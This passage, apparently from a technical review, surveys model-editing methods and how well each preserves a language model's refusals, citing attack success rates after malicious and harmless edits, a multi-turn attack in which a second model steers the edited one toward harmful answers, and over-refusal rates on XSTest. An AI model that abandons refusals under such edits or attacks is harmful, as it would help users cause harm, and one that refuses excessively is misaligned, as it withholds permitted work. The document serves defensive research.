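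The refused questions that SAME protects come from BeaverTails, and the test questions most likely do too, so SAME might protect refusals less well on other kinds of requests. Another test provides some evidence against this. In it, a second language model tried to steer the edited model toward harmful answers over up to ten rounds of conversation. After a series of edits that were 20% malicious, this worked in 2 of 82 conversations when the model was edited with SAME, 17 with MEMIT and 51 with AlphaEdit. Wang and colleagues give no result for an unedited model and did not run this test after purely harmless editing.

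The paper acknowledges that SAME may let through false facts that look harmless, so an operator still has to check whether the edits are true.

### Methods that limit weight changes in general

RECT, PRUNE and SPHERE reduce the weight change without using any information about refusals. SPHERE comes from Liu and colleagues' work on hyperspheres. It finds the main directions of the original weight matrix, collects them in a matrix U, and multiplies each edit by I − αUUᵀ, where α here sets how much of the edit to remove along those directions. Unlike AlphaEdit, it needs no text sample to find the directions it protects.

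SPHERE improved editing scores by an average of 16.41% over AlphaEdit, the best of the other methods tested. Its creators also tested mathematical reasoning, inference between sentences and question answering, but there seem to be no published tests of refusals. Refusals might survive better when the main directions of a matrix stay the same, but they could also depend on a minor direction that SPHERE allows edits to change.

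The only refusal measurements found for RECT and PRUNE were taken after 100 malicious edits, and in those tests neither method protected refusals better than MEMIT. On Llama, the attack success rate (ASR) was 56.7% with RECT, 36.6% with PRUNE and 34.3% with MEMIT. On Qwen, it was 21.7% with RECT, 26.7% with PRUNE and 20.9% with MEMIT.

These results may not apply to harmless edits, where limiting the size of the weight change could help. In the BetaEdit experiments, however, RECT reduced the accumulated weight change but also made the edits noticeably less successful.

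### Leaving the weights unchanged

Editing methods such as GRACE and SERAC keep new facts outside the original weights. In principle, a harmful question that matches no stored fact gets the same answer as before, so refusals should survive any number of edits.

In tests by Li and colleagues, however, the MMLU score of the base version of Llama-2-7B fell from 45.9% to 42.7% after 10 GRACE edits, 24.0% after 50 and zero after 100. If the weights were unchanged, either GRACE was altering answers to unrelated exam questions or the experiment was faulty. Li and colleagues also warn that these editors don't work with several common programs for running language models, and that searching the stored facts takes longer as more are added.

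No known study has measured refusals after a long series of harmless edits with GRACE, SERAC or IKE, so the argument for these methods rests on their design.

*Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing for Safer Localized LLM Adaptation* introduces SAGE, which also leaves the weights unchanged. It estimates which directions in the hidden states matter for refusal and keeps its changes perpendicular to them. Because SAGE is designed not to affect refusal, it should be less likely to make a model refuse too much than SAME, which pushes edits toward refusal. The paper tests SAGE on adapting a model to question-answering tasks, not on writing facts into it.

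### Correcting answers as the model writes them

An operator can also leave the edited weights unchanged and adjust the model's output. *SafeInfer* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) computes a vector from examples in which harmful questions get safe answers, and adds it to the model's hidden state. It also fine-tunes a second copy of the model to give harmful answers. As the main model writes, *SafeInfer* lowers the probability of words that this copy favours.

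They tested the method on Llama-2-7B-chat after editing it with ROME. These are the attack success rates in per cent on six sets of harmful questions.

| Question set | Unedited | Edited | Edited, with SafeInfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA | 12.5 | 8.0 | 0 |
| AdvBench | 20.0 | 13.1 | 0 |
| HEx-PHI | 49.1 | 24.5 | 0 |
| NicheHazardQA | 31.6 | 43.6 | 3.2 |
| TechHazardQA | 43.0 | 45.9 | 6.3 |
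| HarmEval | 12.7 | 18.2 | 0 |

SafeInfer greatly reduced unsafe answers on every set. The HarmEval result is the least informative, because Banerjee and colleagues built both parts of the method from HarmEval questions. They also don't state what the edits were about, so the table can't show how well SafeInfer repairs damage from harmless edits. Editing itself lowered the rate of unsafe answers on three sets and raised it on the other three.

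Unlike Wang and colleagues' paper, the SafeInfer paper tests for excessive refusal, though only on unedited models. On XSTest, Llama-2 refused 17.8% of the safe prompts without SafeInfer and 20.1% with it. A competing method called SafeDecoding raised the figure to 80.3%. SafeInfer has to run the second model for every answer, and it doesn't repair other damage to the edited model.

### Limiting the number of edits and testing between batches

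Li and colleagues recommend making no more than a few dozen edits with most editing methods, mainly because more edits reduce the model's general ability. But Wang and colleagues found no measurable rise in unsafe answers within the first 1,000 harmless edits, so a single limit is unlikely to suit every method and model.

An operator could set the limit by testing the model's refusals after each batch of edits. Nobody seems to have evaluated this procedure, but the published results for Llama suggest how it would work. For example, an operator could ask 700 harmful questions after every 500 edits and stop if the ASR is more than 3.5 points (about two standard errors) above the unedited model's.

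With AlphaEdit, the operator would stop at 1,500 edits, when the rate had risen by 4.4 points, and would avoid the peak of 21.0% at 2,000 edits. With NSE, the rule would apply at 2,500 edits, and with MEMIT it would never apply. The operator would need to save the weights before each batch to be able to restore them.

Repeated testing will sometimes produce a false alarm, so a second set of questions helps confirm a rise. With SAME, the test questions must also differ from the ones it protects. Each round needs checks for excessive refusal and unusable output.

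### Renewed safety training

Another option is to train the model on refusals again after editing. This might restore them whatever caused the damage, but it could also weaken the model's recall of the new facts or make it refuse too often.

No known study has tested this on a model after a long series of harmless factual edits. The closest work is on fine-tuned models. *EnchTable* (2025) describes a way to restore their safety without extensive retraining, by adding parameters that carry safety training and leaving the existing weights unchanged. The method would need to be tested separately on edited models, and the test would have to check the edited facts as well as the refusals, since the added parameters could affect both.
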